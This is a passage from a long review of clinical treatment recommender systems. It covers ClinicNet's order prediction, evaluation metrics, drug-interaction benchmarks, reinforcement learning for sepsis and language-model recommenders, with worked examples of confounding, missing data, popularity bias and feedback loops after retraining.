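The same four counts exist for other orders, diagnosis codes, laboratory results and treatment teams. After the researchers dropped items that hardly varied, 19,661 columns remained. The data had about 35 million rows from 57,624 patients.

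Wang and colleagues grouped drugs by active ingredient and route, so the counts do not distinguish a small dose of intravenous metoprolol from a large one, and the network cannot suggest a dose. The counts also do not show whether a drug was given before or after a complication in the same time window. A clinician who suspects that the drug caused the complication is therefore using information that the network lacks.

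The network uses each row to calculate 1,639 scores, one for each order that a clinician might place in the next 24 hours. Wang and colleagues started with 14,914 possible orders and kept those that occurred at least 256 times, the same cut-off as in OrderRex. The 1,639 orders account for more than 90% of all ordering, but the other 13,000 or so can never appear on the list.

Most of the 1,639 orders do not follow in any given 24 hours, so a network could look accurate by scoring everything near zero. Wang and colleagues countered this with a weighted loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

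loss = −[w × y × log ŷ + (1 − y) × log(1 − ŷ)]

Here ŷ is the score, and y is 1 if a clinician placed the order and 0 otherwise. A weight w above 1 makes it costlier to miss an order than to suggest an unnecessary one. (A further term discourages extreme settings.)

The weight also inflates the scores that clinicians see. If an order's true probability is p and the weight is w, the score that minimises this loss is wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a weight of 10, an order that clinicians place 10% of the time gets a score of 0.53. A clinician could mistake that score for a 53% probability, so the software should convert scores back to probabilities or show only the ranking.

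Wang and colleagues put each patient in only one of three groups, for training, tuning or testing. They trained on entries from before 2011, tuned on those from 2011 and tested on later ones. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, which can let a program train on practice more recent than the cases it has to predict.

### Precision, recall and the area under the curve

In *Clinical Recommender System*, Noshad, Jankovic and Chen (2020) trained neural networks on data from 6,511 Stanford patients to suggest which tests a hormone specialist would order at a first visit. Researchers score such suggestions by comparing them with what the specialist ordered. For one patient with an overactive thyroid, the software suggested five tests and the specialist ordered six, with three in common.

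Precision is the share of suggestions that the clinician ordered, here 3/5 or 60%. Recall is the share of the clinician's orders that the software suggested, here 3/6 or 50%. The specialist ordered two of the four tests on a checklist drawn from clinical guidelines, so the checklist's precision was 50% and its recall 33%. The other two tests, an antibody test and an iodine scan, counted as errors because the specialist didn't order them at that visit, although a doctor has good reason to consider both for an overactive thyroid.

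Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off. The software suggested every test that scored at least 0.20. A cut-off of 0.25 would have shortened the list to three tests, with 67% precision and 33% recall. It would have excluded a vitamin D test that the specialist ordered, which scored 0.22. Noshad and colleagues found that a fixed cut-off worked better than always showing the same number of tests. With a fixed cut-off, a short list may mean only that few tests scored highly, so the clinician shouldn't assume that little needs doing. The software also used the specialist's identity as an input, so the same patient could get different suggestions with a different specialist.

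The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes ranking performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots recall against the share of unplaced orders that the software wrongly suggests. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen placed order scores higher than a randomly chosen unplaced one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A recommender can have a high AUROC and still produce a poor list. Suppose a clinician places 16 of ClinicNet's 1,639 possible orders. With an AUROC of 0.90, the average placed order ranks below about 160 unplaced ones, which is farther down than anyone will scroll. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list, because it averages the precision at the rank of each placed order.

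ClinicNet's AUROC was 0.902, against 0.805 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. Its average precision was 0.240, against 0.176. At the recall used in the earlier comparison with order sets, about 0.47, precision was 32% for ClinicNet, 20% for logistic regression and 15% for the order sets. ClinicNet's advantage over logistic regression is less certain than its advantage over the order sets, because Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for the network but describe only a basic training method for logistic regression, with a single pass through the data. Rendle and colleagues' results show how much careful tuning can improve a simple method.

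A diabetes study shows why recommenders should be compared with simple rules. *A Hybrid Neural Collaborative Filtering and Word Embedding Approach* (Chen, Mohd Noah and Li, 2026) combined learned lists of numbers representing patients and drugs with clinical facts to predict which of 11 diabetes drugs a hospital patient was taking. It reported 90% accuracy, 77% precision and 42% recall. Patients were not taking the drug in 86% of the patient–drug pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would be 86% accurate. About 67% of the patients took insulin, and from the study's counts, a rule that recommended insulin alone to every patient would have about 67% precision and about 44% recall. The network's inputs also included whether the patient was taking any diabetes drug, which reveals part of the answer.

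The records date from 1999 to 2008, before SGLT2 inhibitors were on sale. To include newer drugs, the researchers used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to find drugs with similar written descriptions. For metformin, it returned liraglutide, dulaglutide and insulin degludec. Doctors add these to metformin, but all three are injections, and a similar description is not evidence that a particular patient would benefit.

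### Suggesting order sets that a committee has approved

When ClinicNet predicts which of 610 existing order sets a clinician will use next, it can suggest only lists of orders that a hospital committee has written. A clinician can read every item before ordering, and the hospital can trace each list to the people responsible for it. Wang and colleagues expected clinicians to find this more acceptable, because doctors who tried an earlier recommender were uneasy about suggestions they could not interpret.

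Wang and colleagues compared the network with a simple count of how often clinicians used each order set for each admission diagnosis. The network had better average precision, 0.311 against 0.199, but the count had a slightly better AUROC, 0.975 against 0.960. They consider average precision more relevant because a clinician looks only at the top of the list. The count also probably had an unfair advantage, because it used records from all years, including the test years. A hospital that cannot maintain a neural network could get part of the benefit from a table of counts, which a clinician can also understand.

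The test included only moments when a clinician used an order set within the next 24 hours, so it did not measure whether the software would withhold suggestions when no set was suitable. An order set approved by a committee can also be wrong for a particular patient, such as a pneumonia set suggested for someone whose breathlessness comes from heart failure.

### Drug combinations and interactions

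A doctor who prescribes several drugs has to consider how they work together. Researchers have built a long series of neural networks for this task and tested them mostly on MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, define the task as predicting a patient's current set of drugs from the diagnoses and procedures of the current admission and the records of earlier admissions.

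GAMENet, an early example from 2019, uses separate recurrent networks for diagnoses and procedures, according to the survey *Knowledge-based Biomedical Data Science 2019* (2019). A recurrent network updates a running summary after each visit in order, so it keeps information about sequence that ClinicNet's counts lose. GAMENet combines the summaries with a stored memory of earlier visits and two maps of the drugs, one linking drugs that doctors prescribe together and the other linking drugs known to interact.

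*SafeDrug* (2021) added information about each drug's molecular structure and a penalty for interactions. In its simplest form, such a penalty adds the following amount to the training loss:

β × Σ ŷ(i) × ŷ(j)

The sum covers every pair of drugs i and j with a known interaction, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two such drugs score 0.8 and 0.7, the pair adds 0.56β to the penalty. If the second score drops to 0.2, the pair adds only 0.16β. Training therefore pushes at least one of the scores down, unless the records strongly support both drugs. SafeDrug adjusts the balance between accuracy and avoiding interactions during training.

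A penalty discourages bad combinations without ruling them out. Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, kept the network's scores unchanged and set a firm limit on interactions when choosing the final list. They found that removing drugs one at a time gives worse results than comparing whole lists. Suppose the program has to choose two drugs that do not interact. Drug A scores 0.9 but interacts with both B (0.8) and C (0.7), and drug D scores 0.1. A step-by-step method starts with A and B, removes B, cannot add C and ends up with A and D, which total 1.0. Comparing whole lists finds B and C, which total 1.5. The second list scores higher, but a clinician may know that A is the one drug this patient cannot do without.

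Even the strictest of the three main settings allowed 8% of the drug pairs in a list to interact. The lists averaged about 27 drugs, which make 351 pairs, so about 28 pairs could interact in one patient's list. Agarwal and colleagues say that "safety" in their study means only this benchmark constraint. *GRAIN* (2026), which represents drugs by their active ingredients, similarly warns that interaction rates measure agreement with particular reference lists.

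Those reference lists are questionable. *HiRef* (2025) notes that the usual one, TWOSIDES, comes from statistical associations with side effects, and that doctors prescribe many of the pairs it labels as harmful. When Agarwal and colleagues tightened the limit from 13.6% to 8%, agreement with past prescriptions fell from 0.421 to 0.403 on the Jaccard score, which is the number of drugs on both the recommended and prescribed lists divided by the number on either. The questionable labels probably explain part of this trade-off. Some of the lost agreement may be harmful prescribing that the limit removed, and some may be sensible combinations that doctors monitor closely, but the score does not distinguish between them.

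Progress on the benchmark has been modest. *Learning Collective Medication Effects via Multi-level Abstraction for Medication Recommendation* (2026) lists Jaccard scores of about 0.50 for GAMENet, 0.51 for SafeDrug and 0.53 for the later MoleRec on the same data. Scores from different papers are often not comparable because researchers prepare the data differently (*RES-MR*, 2026).

The benchmark is also a poor test of treatment choices in chronic disease, such as choosing a second drug for type 2 diabetes. *Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) objects that MIMIC covers only intensive care and contains no data on symptoms. Many studies, including HiRef, exclude patients with only one visit. *DNMDR* (2025) counts a shorter drug list as a better result, so leaving out a drug that the patient needs can improve a model's results. Kang and colleagues found that most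 methods do badly on rarely prescribed drugs and often fail to predict them at all.

A clinician can check the interacting pairs in a suggested list against an ordinary drug reference. If the software sets a firm limit on interactions, it could also show which drug it left out and which interaction was responsible. If interactions are penalized during training instead, the drug just gets a low score, and the clinician can't tell from the screen whether the drug is unsuitable for this patient or the penalty lowered its score.

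### Scoring a treatment by what follows it

Reinforcement learning needs a way to estimate the long-term result of each action. One common method, Q-learning, does this one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of action a for a patient in state s, r is the reward for the next period, and γ again gives later periods less weight. The last term uses the score of the best action available in s′, the patient's state at the end of the period. The program applies the formula repeatedly to stored records until the scores settle.

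Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a clinician is deciding whether to give more fluid. Giving it earns 0.4 points over the next four hours but leaves the patient in a state whose best action scores 0.1, so the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.49. Withholding it earns 0.2 points but leads to a state whose best action scores 0.5, so the total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. Withholding fluid ranks first even though the patient does worse in the next four hours. A clinician who sees only the ranking could easily mistake this for an error.

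Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used this approach for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They described each patient by 48 measurements every four hours and allowed 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The program learned entirely from past intensive care stays, so it could not try a dose to see what happened. Its scores are unreliable for combinations that doctors rarely used, and choosing the highest score tends to favor those that are too high by chance. Tan and colleagues therefore used a conservative version that lowers the scores of unusual actions. This is sensible, but a low score may then reflect a lack of data rather than expected harm.

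The reward matters just as much. Many sepsis systems give points only for survival, so they treat a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital severely disabled as equal successes. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade discharge summaries from 1 to 5, then trained a second network to give points so that better-graded stays earned higher totals. In estimates from past records, the resulting treatment policy was associated with more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock, with similar mortality. The policy was not used to treat patients.

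The grades reflect judgements that a clinician might question. A death after rapid or possibly preventable deterioration gets a 1, while a death after a long and largely irreversible illness gets a 2. This ordering makes sense as a measure of whether better treatment could have helped, but a family might not agree that the slower death was the better outcome.

When people write the reward by hand, a clinician can read how many points it subtracts for a stroke or a death. When the reward is learned, one network assigns the points and another predicts them, so the clinician has no table of points to read. The clinician can still inspect the measurements, the grading scale and the scores of all 25 actions. Researchers have also tested reinforcement learning in a trial of insulin dosing, where doctors see the effect of a dose much sooner than the effects of most diabetes treatment.

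### Recommendations written by a language model

A large language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, given all the text before it. For an answer with pieces w₁, w₂ and so on, the probability is

P(answer | record) = P(w₁ | record) × P(w₂ | record, w₁) × …

The record can include free text, so the model can use details that ClinicNet's counts would leave out, such as a note that the patient is afraid of needles. The clinician's question is also part of the text, and rewording it can change the advice.

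ClinicNet always scores the same 1,639 items, whereas a language model can output the name of any drug, including one that the hospital does not stock, and can add a dose and a reason. But a drug that is absent from the language model's answer has no visible score, so the clinician cannot tell whether it was a close second or played no part in the calculation. Suppose that after the words "add the drug", the model gives a probability of 0.5 to empagliflozin and 0.3 to semaglutide. If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it may recommend empagliflozin on one run and semaglutide on the next for the same patient. Developers can make the answer repeatable by having the software always pick the most probable word, but this does not make the answer more likely to be right.

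Some developers instead use a language model to score a fixed list of drugs, and Kang and colleagues describe three examples. LEADER adds a scoring layer to the model and predicts all the drugs at once. LAMO and FLAME prompt the model for a yes-or-no answer on each candidate drug, and FLAME then refines the resulting list. These designs restore a score for every drug, so a clinician can at least see which drugs ranked just below the recommended ones. However, LAMO and FLAME rely on discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay and so don't have when choosing drugs on the first day.

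Kang and colleagues' system, GenRxR, uses a language model to invent patient records for drugs that appear in few real ones. The model receives several real patients' records, picks the one in which the rare drug is most plausible, and alters the diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit. This improved predictions for rare drugs by up to 30.9% over the strongest competing system. But if a clinician asked to see the past cases behind such a suggestion, some of them would be invented.

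Fluent text from a language model can hide basic mistakes. *RxEval* (2026), a test of language models on individual prescriptions, found that leading models overlooked allergies that were in the record. One response is to limit what the language model decides. *Personal Care Utility* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system to support patients with type 2 diabetes between appointments. It keeps clinical decisions separate from the wording of messages and uses fixed rules for safety alerts, so a reviewer could check the rules without having to interpret the language model. The proposal does not include a trial.

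### Interpretable networks and explanations after the fact

Some developers build a network so that part of how it works is visible. RETAIN, which *Knowledge-Induced Medicine Prescribing Network for Medication Recommendation* (2023) uses as a comparison, calculates "attention" weights for each past visit and for the codes within it. A screen could show that a March admission received 60% of the weight. The clinician would then know which visit to review, but not whether it raised or lowered the drug's score. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) also warns against confusing attention between drugs with other links. Attention connects two drugs when the network gives weight to one while scoring the other. Other links can mean that doctors prescribe two drugs together, or that a drug treats a particular diagnosis.

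Diaz Ochoa, Csiszár and Schimper (2021) went further in *Medical recommender systems based on continuous-valued logic and multi-criteria decision operators*, fixing the middle layers of a network as approximate AND and OR operations. They tested the network on synthetic patients modelled on people with diabetes and heart failure. It had 116 adjustable settings instead of 293, and its training error was 29.8%, compared with 25.5% for an ordinary network. They accept the higher error for the sake of transparency, but call the network only partly interpretable because the first layer still learns its own combinations of the inputs.

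Their results also show how easily people can find an explanation for a visible weight. Creatinine and a similarly named enzyme ranked as the most important inputs, and Diaz Ochoa and colleagues say this makes sense because creatinine indicates how well patients keep to their treatment. Doctors ordinarily use creatinine to judge kidney function, and the network's weights are compatible with either interpretation.

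The system marks a recommendation as high-confidence when two models agree, one trained on all the patients and the other only on those with good outcomes. Because the second group is part of the first, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained on separate patients would be.

Other explanations are generated after the score, for example by a program that removes one input at a time and reports how far the score changes. This method can fail even for a simple model. Suppose a drug scores 1 if either HbA1c or average glucose is high, and 0 otherwise, and both are high. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so the program would report that neither matters, although together they determine the score. Medical records contain many measurements that overlap like this.

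A language model produces its written reasons in the same way as the rest of its answer, so they are not a record of the calculation that led to the drug. They can still be useful if they refer to facts the clinician can check. RES-MR, for example, produces written reasoning about risks along with its recommendations. If that reasoning says the patient's kidneys are healthy, a clinician can compare the claim with the latest blood test. If the claim is wrong, the clinician has good grounds for refusing the drug without knowing how the network works.

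## Why the predicted treatment can be the wrong one

A clinician can catch a wrong fact about a patient by comparing the recommendation with the latest blood test. Errors that come from how the past records came about are harder to catch. They can make the top recommended treatment wrong even when every fact about the patient is correct and the program has calculated properly.

Recommenders that predict prescriptions, such as ClinicNet or the Tokyo diabetes model, rank the best treatment first only when clinicians already choose it most of the time. Ranking by expected outcome instead, E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*], can also put the wrong treatment first, because the past outcomes used to estimate it can be misleading.

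### How severity can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, doctors gave 100 patients drug A and 100 patients drug B. The table shows how many had their disease under control afterwards.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Drug A does better than drug B by 10 points in both mild and severe cases, but B does better by 14 points overall because doctors gave A mostly to severely ill patients, who do worse on either drug. A recommender without data on severity can use only the overall results, so it ranks B first for everyone.

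A recommender that predicts prescriptions would suggest the wrong drug for mild cases even if its data included severity. Doctors gave B to 80% of those patients, so it would suggest B, although A had better results. For severe cases it would suggest A, the better drug, but only because doctors preferred it there.

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute it to an overlooked variable that is unevenly distributed between the groups. *Causal Confirmation Measures* describes a real example in which two treatments for kidney stones had overall success rates of 83% and 78%, but the treatment with the lower overall rate did better for both small and large stones.

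The table shows confounding by indication, a distortion that arises because the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe late in diabetes. The risk of a heart attack is already high by then, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks. A recommender that ranked drugs by how often patients later had heart attacks could rank insulin lower for that reason alone.

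Developers can't always solve this by adding a severity column. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* points out that the choice of drug depends on the prognosis an individual professional has in mind. A doctor's impression that a patient is getting worse may never reach the record. *Causal knowledge graph analysis identifies adverse drug effects*, a study of drug harms, had no measure of severity and used the number of other illnesses and drugs as a rough substitute.

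A clinician looking at one patient knows how ill that patient is and, if the screen lists the model's inputs, can see that severity is not among them. But the clinician cannot tell from one patient whether the omission favours A or B.

### What adjustment can repair

If the records do include severity, the repair is simple. The program calculates each drug's success rate separately for mild and severe cases, then averages the two according to how common each is among all the patients:

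E[*Y*(*a*)] = Σ P(*Y* = 1 | *a*, *s*) × P(*s*)

Here *s* is severity, and *Y* = 1 means the disease is under control. Half of the 200 patients have mild disease, so the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% for A and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% for B.

Another method uses the propensity score, which *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases* defines as the probability of receiving a treatment given the patient's characteristics. Patients with mild cases had a 20% chance of receiving A, so each who received it counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Each patient with a severe case who received A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted success rate is (18 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) / 200 = 70%, as before. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) used this kind of weighting for ordinary recommenders, whose users choose which items to rate.

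Off-policy evaluation applies the same idea to a whole rule for choosing treatments. It estimates how past patients would have done if their doctors had followed a different rule:

V(π) = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] × *Y*ᵢ

For each patient i, μ is the probability that the past doctors would choose the treatment the patient received, and π is the probability that the new rule would choose it. The invented data give these results:

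| Rule | Disease under control |
|---|---|
| Give everyone A | 70% |
| What the doctors did | 65% |
| Copy the doctors' most common choice for each severity | 65% |
| Give everyone B | 60% |

In this case, a recommender that copies the doctors' choices would not improve on them. A recommender without severity data would recommend B for every patient and do worse than the doctors.

Developers can check some of the assumptions behind these estimates. One is that doctors sometimes gave each treatment to each kind of patient. If only one mild case in 100 had received A, that patient would stand in for all 100, and the estimate for mild cases would be either 0% or 100%. Developers can look for such gaps, but only using the patient characteristics that the records contain. They can also check, at least partly, whether a drug's name in the records means the same dose and length of treatment that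 a clinician would prescribe today.

The records cannot show whether an unrecorded factor affected both the choice of drug and the outcome. Without the severity column, each patient in the example appears to have had a 50% chance of receiving either drug, and weighting gives back the original 58% and 72%. A fair comparison in which B really was better could have produced the same records, so no analysis of them can determine whether B is better or severity distorted the comparison. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call the assumption of no unmeasured confounding untestable.

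Researchers can still work out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse B's 14-point lead. If the factor has two levels, it must change the success rate by more than 14 points among patients on the same drug. Severity changes it by 40 points. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* makes a similar comparison for the kidney stones, where success differed by 16 points between stone sizes and by 5 between treatments. A doctor who can't think of any unrecorded factor strong enough to reverse the ranking has some reason to trust it.

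*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists other partial remedies, including negative controls and comparisons between new users of drugs for the same condition. A negative control can be an outcome that the drug could not plausibly affect. If the drug seems to affect it, something is still distorting the comparison. Random allocation goes further because it balances unmeasured factors as well as measured ones, as *Pharmacoepidemiology for nephrologists* explains. Trials are expensive, but a small one can help correct estimates from a large database. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes this approach for ordinary recommenders, using a few unbiased ratings to help correct a model trained on many biased ones.

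### Results that are missing for a reason

Suppose drug C controls glucose in 60 of 100 patients and drug D in 50 of 100. Drug D requires regular safety tests, so all its patients come back and have their HbA1c measured. On drug C, patients who feel well often skip the appointment, so only half of those with controlled glucose return, compared with 90% of the others. The records contain 66 results for drug C, of which 30, or 45%, show controlled glucose. Drug D therefore ranks first with 50%.

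Weighting can correct for missing tests if the record includes the reasons patients missed them, such as a long journey to the clinic. It doesn't work here because whether patients return depends on the missing result itself. The best remedy is to contact a random sample of the patients who stayed away. For drug C, 30 of the 34 missing patients were doing well, so even a small sample would probably reveal the problem.

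Missing inputs can mislead in a similar way. When a model's inputs are counts, as ClinicNet's are, a zero for a laboratory test may mean that no doctor thought the test necessary, or that another hospital performed it.

The clinician can see when a result is missing for the current patient and ask why, but cannot see that 34 patients are missing from drug C's score unless the software prints "66 of 100 measured" next to it.

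### Common treatments and uncommon patients

Recommenders tend to favour treatments that are already common, which is known as popularity bias. In *Recommending best course of treatment based on similarities of prognostic markers*, Sudhanshu, Punn and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that collaborative filtering has this bias. If similar patients have not received a treatment, the recommender is unlikely to suggest it, even if it would work better than the others.

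When a recommender predicts prescriptions, popularity largely determines the score. Recommenders that predict outcomes can favour common treatments too, because developers often pull scores based on few patients towards the average:

adjusted score = (*n* × *m* + *k* × *M*) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of patients on the treatment, *m* is their average result, *M* is the average for all treatments, and *k* sets how strongly the program pulls each treatment's score toward *M*. Suppose *M* is 0.60 and *k* is 20. A rare treatment averaging 0.80 in 5 patients scores (4 + 12) / 25 = 0.64. A common treatment averaging 0.70 in 500 patients scores (350 + 12) / 520 = 0.70 and ranks first.

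This caution is reasonable, since five good results could easily be luck. But a clinician could mistake 0.64 for a judgment of the treatment when it mostly reflects a lack of data, which is another reason to show the number of patients behind each score. Propensity weighting can correct for uneven use, but only if enough patients received the treatment. Otherwise someone has to collect new data, preferably in a trial. A specialist will probably notice that a familiar drug is missing or oddly low on the list, but a generalist who is using the software because they don't know all the options probably won't.

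Data are also scarce for patients with rare conditions or with several conditions at once. Lozhkina and colleagues studied 853 Swiss courses of treatment, of which 46% involved chronic kidney disease and 14% involved heart failure. If the two conditions were independent, about 55 courses would involve both, or 11 for each of five drug classes if spread evenly. Only about one course per class would also involve a third condition that affects 10% of patients.

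Models deal with this by pooling patients. They may assume, for example, that kidney disease changes a drug's effect by the same amount whether or not the patient has heart failure. This produces a ranking for everyone, but the ranking will be wrong if the conditions interact. When there are too few comparable patients, withholding the ranking and relying on fixed safety rules and the clinician's judgement is safer. Errors from pooling are probably the easiest failure to notice at the bedside, because the clinician knows that the patient has an unusual combination of illnesses and only needs to know which of them the model took into account.

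### Unequal care in the records

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, and doctors gave the better drug to 60% of one group and 30% of the other. A recommender that suggests what most doctors did will suggest the drug to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If clinicians followed it, the gap would grow from 30 percentage points to 100. Removing group membership from the model's inputs may not help, because a postcode or clinic name can indicate the group.

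Ranking by outcome can reproduce the inequality in another way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a group that has historically received poor care. An accurate model will predict poor outcomes for that group. If clinicians then reserve a scarce treatment for the patients with the best predicted outcomes, the group will keep receiving poor care, and the model will still look accurate.

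*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that models trained on existing practice could amplify its biases through feedback. At the time, researchers had observed this in predictive policing but not in healthcare.

A hospital can look for unequal recommendations by comparing what the system suggests for patients from different groups with the same clinical need. It should judge that need from measurements such as HbA1c rather than from past prescriptions, which may already reflect the inequality. A clinician looking at one patient is very unlikely to notice it, because the suggested drug is plausible and is what local doctors usually prescribe for such patients.

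### New drugs and changed guidelines

Even good records go out of date. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists changes in technology, policy, behaviour and population among the causes. It gives the example of new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, which made older prediction models less accurate.

A recommender can keep ranking an old drug first for years after guidelines change. Suppose doctors chose the drug 90% of the time before the change and 10% of the time afterwards, and the recommender trains on the last five years of prescriptions. One year after the change, the old drug's share of the training data is (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 5 = 74%. The drug stays in first place until two and a half years after the change. Training on only the last year of prescriptions would help the recommender adapt faster,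 but it would leave even fewer patients with rare conditions to learn from.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends monitoring continuously, investigating the cause of any decline in performance, and repeating all the original tests after each update. A hospital also needs a faster way to handle urgent changes, such as a fixed rule that removes a withdrawn drug the same day. Only clinicians who have read the new guideline will immediately notice an outdated suggestion. Showing the date of the newest records on the screen would at least prompt others to wonder whether the suggestion is out of date.

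Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) note that updating a model with new data is necessary but can introduce new risks. One is that the recommender has already influenced the new data.

### When a recommender retrains on its own advice

When clinicians accept a recommender's advice, their orders enter the records that developers will use to retrain it. In the mild cases in the first table, doctors chose B 80% of the time, so a recommender trained on those prescriptions suggests B. If it changes the doctor's mind in half of the cases that would otherwise have received A, B's share rises to 90%. The retrained recommender then suggests B with more confidence, but the share of mild cases under control has fallen from 82% to 81%.

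In severe cases the same process raises A's share from 80% to 90%, and the share of patients whose disease is under control goes from 48% to 49%. Overall, agreement between clinicians and the recommender rises from 80% to 90%, so a hospital that judged the software by agreement would report a clear improvement, even though disease control is still 65%.

The loop also reduces the evidence that could correct it. The number of mild cases on A falls from 20 in 100 to 10, and would fall to 5 if it halved again. Soon there would be too few to show that A works better. Testing the recommender on newer records doesn't solve this. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only recommended items receive feedback, and that adding this feedback to the test data biases the evaluation too.

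Studies of ordinary recommenders suggest that the effect of feedback loops varies. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that they made users' choices more alike and left some users worse off than others. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found settings in which they made the recommendations less alike.

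Much of the medical research is about risk scores, which predict events such as death instead of ranking treatments. The mechanism is similar, but the effect may be larger or smaller in recommenders.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a loop in which wrong predictions come true. They used 31,269 intensive care records and a model that predicted death. In the simulation, a doctor who trusted a wrong prediction of death switched the patient to palliative care, and the patient died. The next version of the model then trained on that death. The false positive rate, the share of survivors who the model predicted would die, started at 20% and kept rising. The area under the curve stayed about the same, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and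 it is extreme, since every false alarm that a doctor trusts leads to the patient's death.

The area under the curve can improve while patients do worse. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a cancer centre limits palliative radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours because these patients live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and, when everyone is treated, six-month survival is 70% for patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% for those with fast-growing ones. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group drops to 30%. The area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the groups' survival rates now differ more. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved.

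The reverse can happen when a warning works. If the doctor acts on it and prevents the death, the record then contains a high-risk patient who survived. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with intensive care data, assuming that doctors prevented death in only 5% of the cases the model had correctly flagged. After one round of retraining, specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the survivors the model had correctly left unflagged. At a death rate of about 10%, this would alter roughly as many records as the prevented deaths did, so successful warnings may explain only part of the decline.

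Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a risk model is updated many times. Their analysis assumes a higher score leads doctors to do more. For example, if a patient's untreated risk is 60% and acting on a score reduces that risk to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × score), successive versions of the model give 60%, 42%, 47% and 46%, then settle at about 46%. This is the correct risk for a patient whose doctor acts on the score, but it no longer shows the 60% risk that made action necessary.

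If doctors respond more sharply, the scores may never settle. Suppose they treat everyone with a score above 50%, and treatment cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The next model, trained on the treated patients' outcomes, predicts a 20% risk for similar patients, so doctors stop treating them. Their risk returns to 60%, the following model predicts 60%, and doctors start treating them again.

Evidence from a model in clinical use is more reassuring. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which warns of deterioration on medical wards at a Toronto hospital. They followed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often the model helped prevent an event, then used those estimates to simulate retraining. The area under the curve changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes added up over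 time.

The cleanest remedy is to keep a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, and retrain the model on them. Liley and colleagues recognise that this is ethically difficult because these patients lose any benefit from the model. Developers can instead leave out the records that the model may have altered. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing which records were wrong, but Vaid and colleagues found that similar methods did not restore specificity. Ansari and colleagues propose a causal correction for measuring a deployed model's accuracy. It worked well in simulations, but it again requires the assumption about unmeasured confounding that nobody can test from the records.

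A treatment recommender should at least record what it suggested, whether the clinician saw the suggestion and what the clinician ordered. Without that record, developers cannot tell independent decisions from accepted advice. *Learning from Disagreement* goes further and proposes using overrides as training data.

No clinician could notice a feedback loop from one patient, because each accepted suggestion looks reasonable and matches recent practice. Clinicians can still slow the loop by relying on their own judgement. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, false positives rose more slowly when doctors followed the model 50% to 90% of the time instead of always. In another version, the simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose false positive rate on that data fell even as the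 loop continued, so the doctors trusted it more.

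## Tests on past patient records

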